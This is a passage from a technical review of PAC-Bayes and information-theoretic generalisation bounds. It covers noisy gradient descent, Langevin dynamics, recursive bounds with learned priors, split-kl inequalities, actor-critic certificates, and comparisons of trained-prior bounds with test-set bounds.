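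Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, applied the chain rule to the mutual information between the sample and the whole sequence of weights. As with the oracle prior, this equals the expected KL divergence from the average process. They assumed that the step direction never exceeds a length G, and that the choice of examples does not depend on the current weights. For noise of variance σ², they showed that a step in d dimensions reveals at most (d/2) ln(1 + η²G²/(dσ²)) nats, which is less than η²G²/(2σ²). For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap between risk and empirical risk is then at most

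√( (sum over steps of η²G²/σ²) / (4n) ).

Because the argument covers the whole sequence of weight vectors, the same bound applies to any function of that sequence, such as an average of the last few vectors. If σ² = η, the bound grows as √(ln T) when the step size falls as 1/t, and as √T when the step size is constant.

For example, suppose n = 60,000 and G = 10, with 6,000 steps of size 0.01. With σ² = η, the information is at most 3,000 nats and the expected gap is at most 16 percentage points. But the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 7.7 in every weight, which would destroy most networks unless the gradients kept pulling the weights back. At τ = 60,000, the standard deviation falls to a tolerable 0.045, but the limit on the information rises to 90 million nats and the bound is vacuous.

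Other researchers obtained smaller sums. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, whose work appeared at a conference in 2018, had already used the actual gradient norms instead of a worst-case G. They also showed that weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, makes the contribution of early steps fade. Their PAC-Bayes bound is of the order

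√( (τ/n) · sum over k of ηk · e^(−a(T_N − T_k)/2) · E|gk|² ),

where a is the strength of the weight decay and T_N − T_k is the sum of the step sizes after step k.

The Gaussian example shows why the early steps fade. If the weights shrink by 10% before each step, an old shift contributes less and less to the final position, and new noise obscures what remains. If every stage adds the same shift, the direct KL never exceeds 19 times the KL of a single stage, however many stages there are. The path KL keeps growing because the full sequence includes every old shift.

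Mou and colleagues also used stability to prove a bound of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, but it requires a worst-case limit on the gradients. They explain the benefit of noise with a loss surface that has two valleys separated by a ridge. Without noise, changing one training example can send weights near the ridge into the other valley. Enough noise ensures that the change barely affects the probability of ending in each valley.

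Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, changed the reference process. Instead of standing still apart from the noise, it predicts each step from a random subset of the data. The reference process knows which examples are in each batch. For those in the subset, it uses their actual gradients. For the others, it substitutes the average gradient over the subset. The two processes then differ only by the prediction error ξ, called the incoherence, and the KL for one step is ητ|ξ|²/4. (The paper prints half this value, which changes the resulting bounds by a factor of √2.)

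If the subset leaves out just one example, the prediction is perfect whenever the batch doesn't include that example. With batches of 100 from 60,000 examples, 599 steps out of 600 add nothing to the KL term. The evaluation set has one example, so the KL term is divided by 1, but averaging over which example is left out gives a bound on the gap for the full dataset. Negrea and colleagues found that this split was the best choice for their bounds.

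Across several datasets and architectures, the squared incoherence was between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norm. Since the bound contains a square root, this difference by itself makes the bound 10 to 100 times smaller. The estimated bounds also stayed below the trivial level for many more epochs than those of Mou and colleagues. They were tightest for small step sizes and low inverse temperatures, at which SGLD has difficulty reaching a low training error. They bound an average over datasets, so unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, they don't certify a particular trained network with 95% confidence.

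### A bound that does not grow with training time

All these sums can grow with the number of steps, unless something such as weight decay reduces the contribution of earlier steps. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) avoided summing over the training path in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*. They bounded the direct KL at any time t for Langevin dynamics, the limit of noisy gradient descent on the full dataset as the step size goes to zero.

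Let p0 be the distribution of the initial weights, pt their distribution at time t, and L the training loss. With suitable regularisation, the process has a stationary distribution p∞, proportional to p0(w) · e^(−τL(w)), which further training would leave unchanged. Write L(p) for the average of L over draws from p. Expanding the logarithms gives

KL(pt‖p0) = KL(pt‖p∞) − KL(p0‖p∞) + τ · ( L(p0) − L(pt) ).

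The normalising constant of p∞ cancels. The difference of the first two terms is never positive, for the same reason that the direct KL is at most the path KL. If we pass two distributions through the same random update, the divergence between them cannot increase, and here the update leaves p∞ as it is. Harel and colleagues follow the information theorist Thomas Cover in calling this a second law of thermodynamics. Therefore

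KL(pt‖p0) ≤ τ · ( L(p0) − L(pt) ) ≤ τ · L(p0).

The KL term is at most the inverse temperature times the drop in training loss. It doesn't matter how long training took, how many weights the model has, or whether the process came anywhere near p∞. For any chosen time t, with probability at least 1 − δ over the dataset, the average gap between risk and empirical risk is at most

√( ( τ · L(p0) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

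For a two-class problem with an initial logistic loss of 0.69 and n = 60,000, the margin is 7.6 percentage points at τ = 1,000, 24 points at τ = 10,000 and 59 points at τ = 60,000.

The result requires a non-negative, twice continuously differentiable loss and noise that is equally strong in all directions. The regularisation must also match the initialisation, either as weight decay with a Gaussian start of the corresponding width, or as a box that confines the weights, with a uniform start inside it. Some layers may have weaker regularisation, but this loosens the bound by an amount proportional to the number of weights in those layers. The margin above is for the average over the random process. For a single run, the largest possible initial loss replaces the average, and this may depend on the number of weights if the loss is unbounded.

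Real training takes finite steps, and its noise comes from the choice of batches. The general theorem of Harel and colleagues also covers discrete-step processes, but only if we know a stationary distribution and can bound its density relative to the prior. For ordinary SGD, such a distribution is hard to find, and approximating it would bring back error terms that depend on model size.

Earlier bounds also avoided growth with time, but they could be very large. According to Harel and colleagues' comparison, the bound in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (2019) contains a factor of e^(4τC), where C limits the loss. At τ = 1,000 and C = 0.69, that factor has about 1,200 digits. The bound in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (2021) also depends exponentially on τ, and its constants depend on the dimension.

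Like the bound of Lever and colleagues for Gibbs posteriors, the new bound has about the same margin for real labels as for random ones, because the initial loss is about the same. Using the actual drop in loss does not help, since real labels usually allow at least as large a drop. In experiments on small two-class tasks, including versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Harel and colleagues found noise levels at which the training error plus the margin was below 50%. They say these bounds are still not very tight.

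Their inequality also applies when the temperature changes between stages. It allows any starting distribution, so we can apply it to each stage, as long as p0 remains the common base of the stationary distributions. The direct KL at the end is then at most the sum over stages of τ times the drop in loss during that stage. For example, if a first stage at τ = 1,000 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.30 and a second at τ = 10,000 lowers it to 0.05, the total is 390 + 2,500 = 2,890 nats, compared with 6,400 for a run entirely at τ = 10,000. Doing as much of the learning as possible at a high temperature (low τ) therefore reduces the KL term, regardless of how long each stage lasts.

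### When the predictor is the whole path

In some applications, every stage's output remains in use, so the path KL is the exact cost rather than a loose substitute for the direct KL. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues, 2026) studies optimisation problems with two groups of variables. The usual method alternates between the groups, improving one while holding the other fixed. The paper replaces each of these inner optimisations with a neural network. Each round has its own pair of networks, which starts from the previous pair's weights and trains with all earlier networks frozen. The finished solver runs all the networks in order.

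Their reference process is a random walk. It starts from the initial weights and adds Gaussian noise of spread s at each round. The posterior is the same walk with the actual training shifts added. If Θk denotes the trained weights for round k, the chain rule gives

KL = ( |Θ1 − Θ0|² + … + |ΘK − ΘK−1|² ) / (2s²).

The KL term is thus the cumulative drift of the parameters, and starting each round from the previous weights keeps it small. If the prior were centred at Θ0 in every round, each round would instead add a term for the full distance from Θ0. With eight equal steps in one direction, the total would be 204 units instead of 8. As before, part of this reduction comes from noise, since the networks for round k have a spread of s√k. Every round is evaluated on all N training problems, so this is a case of a reference process fixed in advance.

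The resulting bound limits how far the solver's answer is from the optimum, on average over new problems. It has three terms. The first covers the starting error and shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds. The second covers the networks' training errors and gives less weight to early ones. The third is proportional to √((KL + C)/N), where C is a confidence term, and early drift counts in full there. Running the solver for longer with the last pair of networks adds nothing to the KL.

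Häusner and colleagues tested the method on reconstructing medical CT images and filling in missing entries of a matrix. On CT, the learned solver matched the accuracy of a conventional one about 13 times faster, and about 30 times faster after all the networks were trained further together. The PAC-Bayes bound on the accumulated network errors was informative for the matrix problem, where each round has only 101 trained parameters, but not for CT. The final bound on the distance from the optimum was vacuous in both applications. It also applies to the noisy random walk rather than to the solver in use, which has the exact trained weights.

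## Recursive bounds that keep the evidence from earlier stages, from 2019 onwards

Wu and colleagues object to certifying only the last stage of training because the bound loses the earlier evidence about the prior each time a posterior becomes the next prior. Seldin calls this a "leaky processing pipeline".

We can recover the lost evidence because each of these later priors was once a posterior. The data that trained it can also bound its risk, as long as the KL term measures its distance from a still earlier prior. To extend that bound to the new predictor, we can write the new predictor's risk as the prior's risk plus a difference, which helps if the difference is easier to estimate than the new predictor's risk.

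### Loss relative to a reference predictor

Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019) used such a difference in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, with a single predictor as the reference. In the simplest version, the first part of the data, S1, trains both the prior and a reference predictor h\*, and S2 is the evaluation data. The risk of the posterior Q is then

R(Q) = [ R(Q) − R(h\*) ] + R(h\*).

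With S1 fixed, h\* is a fixed predictor, so a test-set bound applies to R(h\*) without any KL term. The KL term appears only in the bound on the bracketed term, which is the expected excess loss. On a single example, the excess loss of a predictor h is 1 if only h errs, −1 if only h\* errs, and 0 otherwise.

The bound on the bracket is tight when h and h\* rarely differ. If c is the complexity term divided by the number of evaluation examples, the margin is roughly √(2Vc), where V is the average square of the quantity being bounded. V is the error rate for ordinary errors, and the share of examples on which exactly one of the two predictors errs for the excess loss. Mislabelled examples raise the error rate of any good predictor, but they mostly cancel in the excess loss because both predictors get them wrong.

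The PAC-Bayes-kl bound doesn't benefit from this, because it uses only the average of the loss. Applying it to the excess loss requires rescaling that loss from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. An excess loss that is always 0 then becomes a constant ½, and one that is −1 or 1 with equal probability becomes a fair coin. Both have the same average, so the bound makes the same allowance for random fluctuation in both cases, even though the constant doesn't fluctuate.

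Suppose there are 30,000 evaluation examples, a KL term of 300 nats and δ = 0.05. Suppose also that Q and h\* both have an empirical risk of 20%, with only Q wrong on 1% of the examples and only h\* wrong on another 1%.

| Method | Limit on the risk of Q |
|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl bound on the errors of Q | 26.1% |
| Excess loss, rescaled for the PAC-Bayes-kl bound | 34.9% |
| Excess loss, with an inequality that exploits small variance | 23.6% |

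With the wrong inequality, the reference predictor makes the guarantee much worse.

Mhammedi and colleagues proved a suitable inequality. For a quantity X that never exceeds b, and a number η between 0 and 1/b fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected X ≤ average X + C · (average X²) + ln(1/δ)/(ηn), where C = ( −ln(1 − ηb) − ηb ) / (ηb²).

Bernstein's classical inequality contains the expected value of X², which is unknown. The version here uses the observed average instead, which is why it is called "un-expected". For small η, C is close to η/2, and the best η gives the margin of √(2Vc) mentioned above.

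In their main theorem, each half of the data supplies a prior and a reference for evaluating the posterior Q on the other half. This resembles cross-fitting, except that a single Q is trained on all the data. The complexity term contains the sum of the two KL divergences, divided by n, the total number of examples. Because both halves are used to evaluate the same Q, the guarantee covers Q itself rather than an average of two predictors. Even when the error rate is high, the bound is tight if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that a predictor trained on half of the data makes nearly the same errors as the final one.

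In experiments with logistic regression on eight UCI datasets, this bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound on six. On Adult, with 24,130 training examples, this bound was 19.5% and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound was 23.4%, while the test error was 16.8%. On Haberman, with 244 examples, the bounds were 52.1% and 41.1% respectively. The comparison does not isolate the effect of small variance, because the PAC-Bayes-kl bound used a prior centred at the origin while the new bound used learned priors. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, learned priors also improve the older bounds substantially when the algorithm is stable.

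### The split-kl inequality

Bernstein-type inequalities have a weakness of their own, as they are loose when the quantity takes only two values. In *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, Wu and Seldin (2022) avoided the problem by splitting the excess loss into two yes-or-no events:

excess loss = [only h errs] − [only h\* errs],

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The kl inequality is nearly tight for events like these. It gives an upper limit on the probability of the first event and a lower limit on the probability of the second, and the difference between the two limits bounds the expected excess loss. The cost is a union bound over two statements. This inequality produced the 23.6% in the table.

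Wu and Seldin compared four inequalities on simulated samples of 100 draws from −1, 0 and 1. When 0 never occurred and −1 and 1 were equally likely, the ordinary kl inequality was the tightest, with split-kl second. As 0 became more common, the kl inequality became comparatively loose, while split-kl and the un-expected Bernstein inequality stayed close to each other. When nearly all the non-zero values were 1, split-kl matched the best of the others at both ends of the range and was tighter than all of them in the middle. They also warn that if the excess loss is mostly −1 or 1 and the two cancel out, no inequality can give a fast rate, even though the average excess loss is small.

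### The recursive decomposition

With a single split, the excess-loss method still loses evidence because it evaluates both of its terms on S2 alone. The reference h\* is a single weight vector trained on S1. A point mass on h\* has infinite KL divergence from a continuous prior, so S1 can't help bound the risk of h\*.

Wu and colleagues replaced h\* with the whole distribution from the previous stage. Divide the data into T separate batches, S1 to ST. Let π0 be a prior fixed in advance, let π1, …, πT be the distributions that the successive stages produce, and let γt be a number between 0 and 1. Then

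R(πt) = [ R(πt) − γt · R(πt−1) ] + γt · R(πt−1).

This is true for any γt, since the same quantity is subtracted and added. The last term is the risk of a randomised predictor, just like the left-hand side, so the same decomposition applies to it in turn. For three stages it gives

R(π3) = [ R(π3) − γ3R(π2) ] + γ3 · [ R(π2) − γ2R(π1) ] + γ3γ2 · R(π1).

An ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound with prior π0 applies to R(π1). Each bracket needs a PAC-Bayes bound on an excess loss, with πt−1 as the prior and πt as the posterior. The theorem has the following rules.

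| Quantity | Data it may depend on | Data that evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prior π0 | None | |
| First risk, R(π1) | π1 may depend on S1 | All batches, S1 to ST |
| Factor γt | S1 to St−1 | |
| Excess loss at stage t | πt may depend on S1 to St | St to ST |

Stage t uses St and all later batches for evaluation, because the prior πt−1 is independent of them but depends on all earlier batches. St can be included even though it trained πt, because πt is the posterior at this stage and a posterior may depend on its evaluation data. The later batches must not influence πt, because it becomes the prior at stage t + 1. With three batches, S1 is used to evaluate only the first risk, S2 the first risk and one excess loss, and S3 all three terms.

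To estimate the excess loss, the analyst draws a fresh predictor h′ from πt−1 for each evaluation example and compares its error with that of a predictor h from πt. The difference can take four values:

- −γ if only h′ errs
- 0 if neither errs
- 1 − γ if both err
- 1 if only h errs

The three-valued split-kl inequality is loose here, so Wu and colleagues extended it to any finite set of values. They build the loss up from its lowest value by adding one step for each higher value that it reaches, so that four values require three yes-or-no events. For this particular loss, their sum is equivalent to

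excess loss = (1 − γ) · [h errs] + γ · ( [only h errs] − [only h′ errs] ).

Let e, b and a be the observed frequencies of these three events, in the order in which they appear. Write U for the upper limit and L for the lower limit that the kl inequality gives when its right-hand side is

( KL(πt‖πt−1) + ln(6T√nt/δ) ) / nt,

where nt is the number of examples from St onwards. The bound on the excess loss at stage t is then

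Et = (1 − γt) · U(e) + γt · ( U(b) − L(a) ),

and the bound on the risk of πt is

Bt = Et + γt · Bt−1.

The factor 6T in the logarithm comes from a union bound over T stages with three events each. With eight stages, the confidence term is ln 24, or 3.2 nats, larger than in an ordinary bound, which makes little difference with thousands of examples.

### How earlier stages enter the final bound

Applying the formula for Bt repeatedly gives

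BT = ET + γT · ET−1 + γTγT−1 · ET−2 + … + (γT ⋯ γ2) · B1.

The bound from each stage is multiplied by the factors of all later stages. With γ = ½ and eight stages, B1 has a weight of 1/128. A large KL term at the beginning, when the prior is still poor, therefore adds little to the final bound. If every later stage has the same excess-loss bound E, Bt approaches E/(1 − γ), or 2E when γ = ½. Adding stages cannot bring Bt below that level unless E also falls.

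The bound improves from one stage to the next only if γt is less than 1 − Et/Bt−1. Wu and colleagues use γt = ½ throughout. Because γt must not depend on St or later batches, they suggest choosing it from a grid of values fixed in advance and using a union bound to account for the choice.

For the split-kl version, however, this restriction is stricter than necessary. Substituting Et into the formula for Bt gives

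Bt = (1 − γt) · U(e) + γt · ( Bt−1 + U(b) − L(a) ).

None of the limits U(e), U(b) and L(a) involves γt, so the bound holds simultaneously for every γt between 0 and 1, and the analyst can choose γt after seeing all the data. For given distributions, the best choice is always 0 or 1, because Bt is a weighted average of two bounds. The first, U(e), is the ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound for πt with the learned prior πt−1, and doesn't use the earlier bounds. The second adds a limit on how much the risk has changed to the previous stage's bound. With γ = ½, the result is halfway between the two, so it is never lower than the smaller one. An intermediate γt may still be useful in the training objective. If the excess loss is instead bounded as a whole, with an inequality such as the un-expected Bernstein inequality, γt must be fixed beforehand.

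### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using the 60,000 training images of each, with five repetitions. They used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 600 units for MNIST and a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. All priors and posteriors were Gaussian. They split the data geometrically, with half in the last batch, a quarter in the one before, and so on. With eight stages, the batches contained 469, 469, 937, 1,875, 3,750, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images. This was meant to move the prior quickly to a good region with little data and keep most of the data for the later stages.

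They compared this with a prior fixed in advance, a prior trained on half of the data, and such a half-data prior combined with the excess loss relative to an ordinary network h\*. The bounds hold with probability 96.5%, which accounts for estimating posterior averages from random draws.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
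| Prior fixed in advance | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Prior from half of the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| The same, with excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 6 stages | 10.1% | 16.6% | 19.8% | 25.5% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

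With two stages, the recursive bound was much worse than the excess-loss bound on both datasets, although the recursive method had a lower test error. On MNIST, the recursive bound was still slightly worse with four stages. The difference comes from the references the two methods used. In the two-stage run, the first-stage bound was 37.0%, and half of it contributed 18.5 percentage points to the final bound of 32.1%. The excess-loss method used a reference network with an error of 2.6% on the evaluation data and a risk of at most 2.9%.

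The next table shows the eight-stage run on MNIST. Its KL terms, in nats, are approximate because they are the published ratios multiplied by the number of evaluation examples.

| Stage | Evaluation examples | KL from previous stage | Excess-loss bound Et | Risk bound Bt | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 540 nats | | 61.2% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 59,500 | 1,850 nats | 11.4% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
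| 3 | 59,100 | 770 nats | 12.5% | 33.6% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 58,100 | 290 nats | 9.9% | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 56,300 | 110 nats | 8.3% | 21.7% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 52,500 | 50 nats | 7.6% | 18.5% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 45,000 | 36 nats | 7.3% | 16.6% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 30,000 | 18 nats | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.7% |

The KL term fell by a factor of about 100 between the second stage and the last. Discounting reduces the contribution of the poor first bound of 61.2% to only 0.5 percentage points of the final 15.8%, while the last two stages contribute 7.4 and 3.7. If further stages also had an excess-loss bound of 7.4%, the risk bound would approach 14.8%, so more stages would have gained little at this γ. On Fashion-MNIST, the last excess-loss bound was 11.7%, and the corresponding limit is 23.4%, compared with the 24.2% achieved.

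### When the earlier evidence helps

These results do not show that the recursive formula gives a better bound than certifying only the last stage. In the eight-stage run on MNIST, the last posterior has an empirical risk of about 10% and is only 18 nats from its prior. With 30,000 evaluation examples, the ordinary bound U(e) for this posterior is about 12%, including the allowance for random draws. This bound uses the same posterior, prior and data as the last stage of the recursion, and the theorem's union bound already covers it. The ordinary bound is about 21% on Fashion-MNIST, where the recursion gives 24.2%, and about 24% in the two-stage run on MNIST, where the recursion gives 32.1%.

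Much of the improvement over the older methods therefore seems to come from the better posterior that training in stages produced, rather than from carrying the evidence forward. The training objective probably contributed. At each stage, Wu and colleagues compute the loss on the new batch but divide the KL term by the number of examples that will eventually be used to evaluate the stage. In the first of eight stages, they compute the loss on 469 images but divide the KL term by 60,000, so the distribution can move much further from the prior than if they divided by 469. This may overfit the small batch, but the bound remains valid because the final evaluation includes all the later batches. Seldin writes that the larger divisor usually works better in practice.

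With a geometric split, certifying only the last stage wastes little evidence, because the last batch contains half of the data. Using the other half perfectly could at most halve the complexity term. The case for recursion is stronger when the last batch is small. Suppose the previous stage has a risk bound of 11%, and the second and final stage has 1,000 new examples, a KL term of 5 nats and an empirical risk of 10%. Only the old predictor is wrong on 0.5% of the examples, and only the new one is wrong on another 0.5%. At δ = 0.05, the ordinary bound on the new batch is 15.7%, whereas adding a bound on the change in risk to the previous bound gives 13.7%. The recursion gives 14.7% with γ = ½ and the full reduction to 13.7% with γ = 1.

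Small final batches are common when data arrive over time and the analyst can't choose the split. Wu and colleagues leave experiments in this setting to future work. Their method would require storing every intermediate distribution there, because it would also use new data to evaluate earlier stages. For sequential data, Haddouche and Sakhi instead keep one prior throughout. Wu and colleagues note that the two approaches can be combined by updating the posterior several times between changes of the prior.

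The recursion also requires independent examples from one distribution and a new batch for each stage, so it does not cover repeated training on the same dataset. Finally, the certified predictors are weak. A test error of 9.7% is high for MNIST, and the reference network h\*, trained normally on half the data, had a test-set bound of 2.9%.

### Certificates for actor-critic reinforcement learning

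Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) applied the recursion to simulated robots in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates how much reward will follow. Tasdighi and colleagues trained policies, the actors' rules for choosing actions, with an existing algorithm called REDQ, froze them, and ran each for 100 episodes to collect data. A separate randomised network then learned to predict the discounted return from each state, the sum of future rewards with later rewards counting less. The certificate limits the squared error of these predictions, so it does not directly limit the chance that a robot falls or causes harm.

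The experiments covered five walking, running and hopping tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. Each task had five independently trained policies, each saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, for a total of 75 policies. With six stages, the batches contained 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50 episodes. Tasdighi and colleagues again set the scaling factor to ½. Because the prediction error is not a yes-or-no loss, they used a version of split-kl that divides it into a part above and a part below a threshold.

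The table gives the average bound over the five policies after 300,000 steps, as a normalised prediction error.

| Task | Prior fixed in advance | Prior from half of the data | Recursive, 2 stages | Recursive, 6 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.115 | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.074 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.115 | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.066 |
| Hopper | 0.188 | 0.117 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Humanoid | 0.247 | 0.206 | 0.258 | 0.244 |
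| Walker2d | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.076 |

Tasdighi and colleagues conclude that recursion tightens the bounds and that deeper recursion generally gives the tightest bounds. Their detailed results support only part of this. For the fully trained policies, six stages gave a lower bound than two in 23 of 25 cases. But the non-recursive bound with a prior from half the data was lower than the six-stage bound for 55 of the 75 policies.

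This pattern resembles the one on MNIST. For one fully trained Humanoid policy, both methods had a test error of 0.107, but the non-recursive bound, which uses a single split, was 0.229 and the six-stage recursive bound was 0.269. The recursion did better where training in stages led to a much better predictor. For one early Walker2d policy, six stages gave a test error of 0.059 and a bound of 0.191, while the single split gave a test error of 0.272 and a bound of 0.416.

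The recursive bounds tracked the test errors, with a correlation above 0.9 on almost all tasks for the better-trained policies. For the early Hopper policies, the correlation rose from 0.4 with a fixed prior to 0.65 with six stages. Tasdighi and colleagues report that on Humanoid, six stages gave margins as small as the non-recursive methods gave with twice the data. At the full data size, however, the non-recursive bound with a learned prior was lower than the recursive one for all five fully trained Humanoid policies.

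A more basic problem is that the examples are not independent. The returns of states from the same episode share most of their future rewards. To reduce this dependence, Tasdighi and colleagues kept only every third or every fifth state. But with their discount factor of 0.99, if rewards are steady, about 95% of a state's return still comes from rewards it shares with the state five steps later. The number of independent observations is therefore much smaller than the sample size in the denominator, and the theorem does not guarantee the stated confidence level.

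## Whether a bound with a trained prior explains generalisation, 2020 to 2026

A risk bound can be used to certify a predictor, by putting an upper limit on its error on new data at a stated confidence. It can also be used to explain why a learning method generalises, meaning why its predictors do almost as well on new data as on their training data. A test-set bound can only certify a predictor. It applies equally to a neural network and a table of guesses, so it doesn't explain why either does well.

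Training the prior on more of the data makes a PAC-Bayes bound more like a test-set bound. This approach has produced some very tight bounds, but critics doubt that they explain generalisation or improve on using an ordinary test set.

### Tight certificates from trained priors

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on part of the data and centred a Gaussian prior on its weights. They then used SGD to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound over Gaussian posteriors, and computed the certificate on the remaining data.

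SGD needs a formula with a gradient, and the inversion of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound has no closed form. Earlier work had therefore minimised the version based on Pinsker's inequality, which is loose when the empirical risk is small. For p > q, a sharper inequality is kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p). With c again denoting the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, solving for p gives

R(Q) ≤ ( √(r(Q) + c/2) + √(c/2) )².

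For an empirical risk of 1% and c = 0.01, this limit is 3.7%, compared with 8.1% from Pinsker's inequality and 3.1% from numerical inversion. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this objective and another designed for small losses. Both gave tighter certificates than the older objective on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the training loss stayed large. The older objective also did better in their experiments than in earlier work, so part of the improvement came from how they trained.

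On MNIST, a convolutional network whose prior was trained on half of the data had a certificate of 1.55% and a test error of about 1%. On CIFAR-10, the best certificate was 16.7%, for a 15-layer network whose prior was trained on 70% of the data. The same group's follow-up, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021), found consistently tight certificates on six classification datasets and concluded that learning the prior was crucial.

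### The same datasets with and without a trained prior

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, computed bounds with both kinds of prior. Their untrained prior favours networks with a short description. They trained only within a random subspace of the weights, given by

weights = θ0 + Pw,

where θ0 is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w has d coordinates, far fewer than the network has weights. They rounded each coordinate to one of a few levels and compressed the result. A network with a code of ℓ bits then has a KL term of at most ℓ · ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ. On MNIST, the best code had 1,000 coordinates with seven levels and took up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 2,200 nats.

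For the trained prior, they replaced θ0 with weights trained on part of the data. The table compares their 95% confidence bounds on the error rate with the best earlier results.

| Dataset | Untrained prior, earlier best | Untrained prior, Lotfi and colleagues | Trained prior, earlier best | Trained prior, Lotfi and colleagues | Data used for the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 21.7% | 11.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 50% |
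| Fashion-MNIST | 46.5% | 32.8% | 38% | 10.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 58.2% | 16.7% | 16.6% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 94.6% | none | 44.4% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 96.5% | 93.5% | none | 40.9% | 50% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Several of the earlier figures come from other methods and networks, so the table does not isolate the effect of the prior. Dziugaite and colleagues tested this more directly on MNIST, using the same fully connected network and training objective throughout. Training the prior on 70% of the data lowered the bound from 30.3% to 3.1% and the test error from 11.6% to 2.2%.

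In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) reported a bound of 14.0% on CIFAR-10 for a randomised ResNet-18 with a trained prior, at 99% confidence. Their corresponding MNIST bound was 2.3%, looser than the 1.4% reported in 2022. An ordinary ResNet-18 in the same experiments had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, far below even this newer bound.

### Comparison with test-set bounds

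The best trained-prior bounds of Lotfi and colleagues all had d = 0. This leaves no coordinates to adjust, so the posterior is the network produced by the first training run. The KL term contains only the penalty for having searched over d, which is at most 13 nats for a network with half a million weights. The bound is then practically Hoeffding's inequality applied to held-out data, which has a margin of 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 held-out images from CIFAR-10.

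They also applied Hoeffding's inequality to networks trained on only part of the data and compared the resulting bounds with older PAC-Bayes bounds that used trained priors. The Hoeffding bounds were competitive and sometimes better. The 2026 bound on CIFAR-10 fits this pattern, since its KL term was only 1.6 nats, while its confidence term was about 10.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, made the comparison for 14 certificates from the two papers by Pérez-Ortiz's group. For each certificate, they estimated the test-set bound for the centre of the prior. The five cases below are at 96.5% confidence.

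| Dataset | Evaluation examples | PAC-Bayes bound | Test-set bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| Spambase | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 31.8% | 29.1% | 26.1% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The test-set bound was lower in 13 of the 14 cases, all except Electricity. The comparison is approximate because the test-set bounds match the formula's values when the listed test error is used as the error rate on the evaluation data. The example counts for CIFAR-10 also imply 60,000 training images, but the standard training set has 50,000. Correcting this raises the CIFAR-10 test-set bounds by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which does not change the result.

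The PAC-Bayes bound is at a disadvantage because it covers a network with noise in its weights, has a larger confidence term, and includes a further allowance for estimating the posterior's average error from random draws. Its advantage is that the posterior can learn from the evaluation data, but in these experiments the extra learning rarely lowered the error enough to outweigh the disadvantages.

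PAC-Bayes bounds should compare best with test-set bounds when data are scarce. Suppose we have 30 examples. If we hold out ten and the predictor makes no errors on them, the test-set bound at δ = 0.05 is 26%. A PAC-Bayes bound on all 30, also with no errors, is lower if the KL term is below 3.6 nats. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues studied this setting in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021). They used artificial one-dimensional classification tasks, simple enough to optimise both the prior and the form of the bound numerically over many tasks. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with test-set bounds based on Chernoff's inequality, but the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees.

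For certifying a single predictor, then, a trained prior has seldom beaten a held-out set.

### Certifying a network through a surrogate

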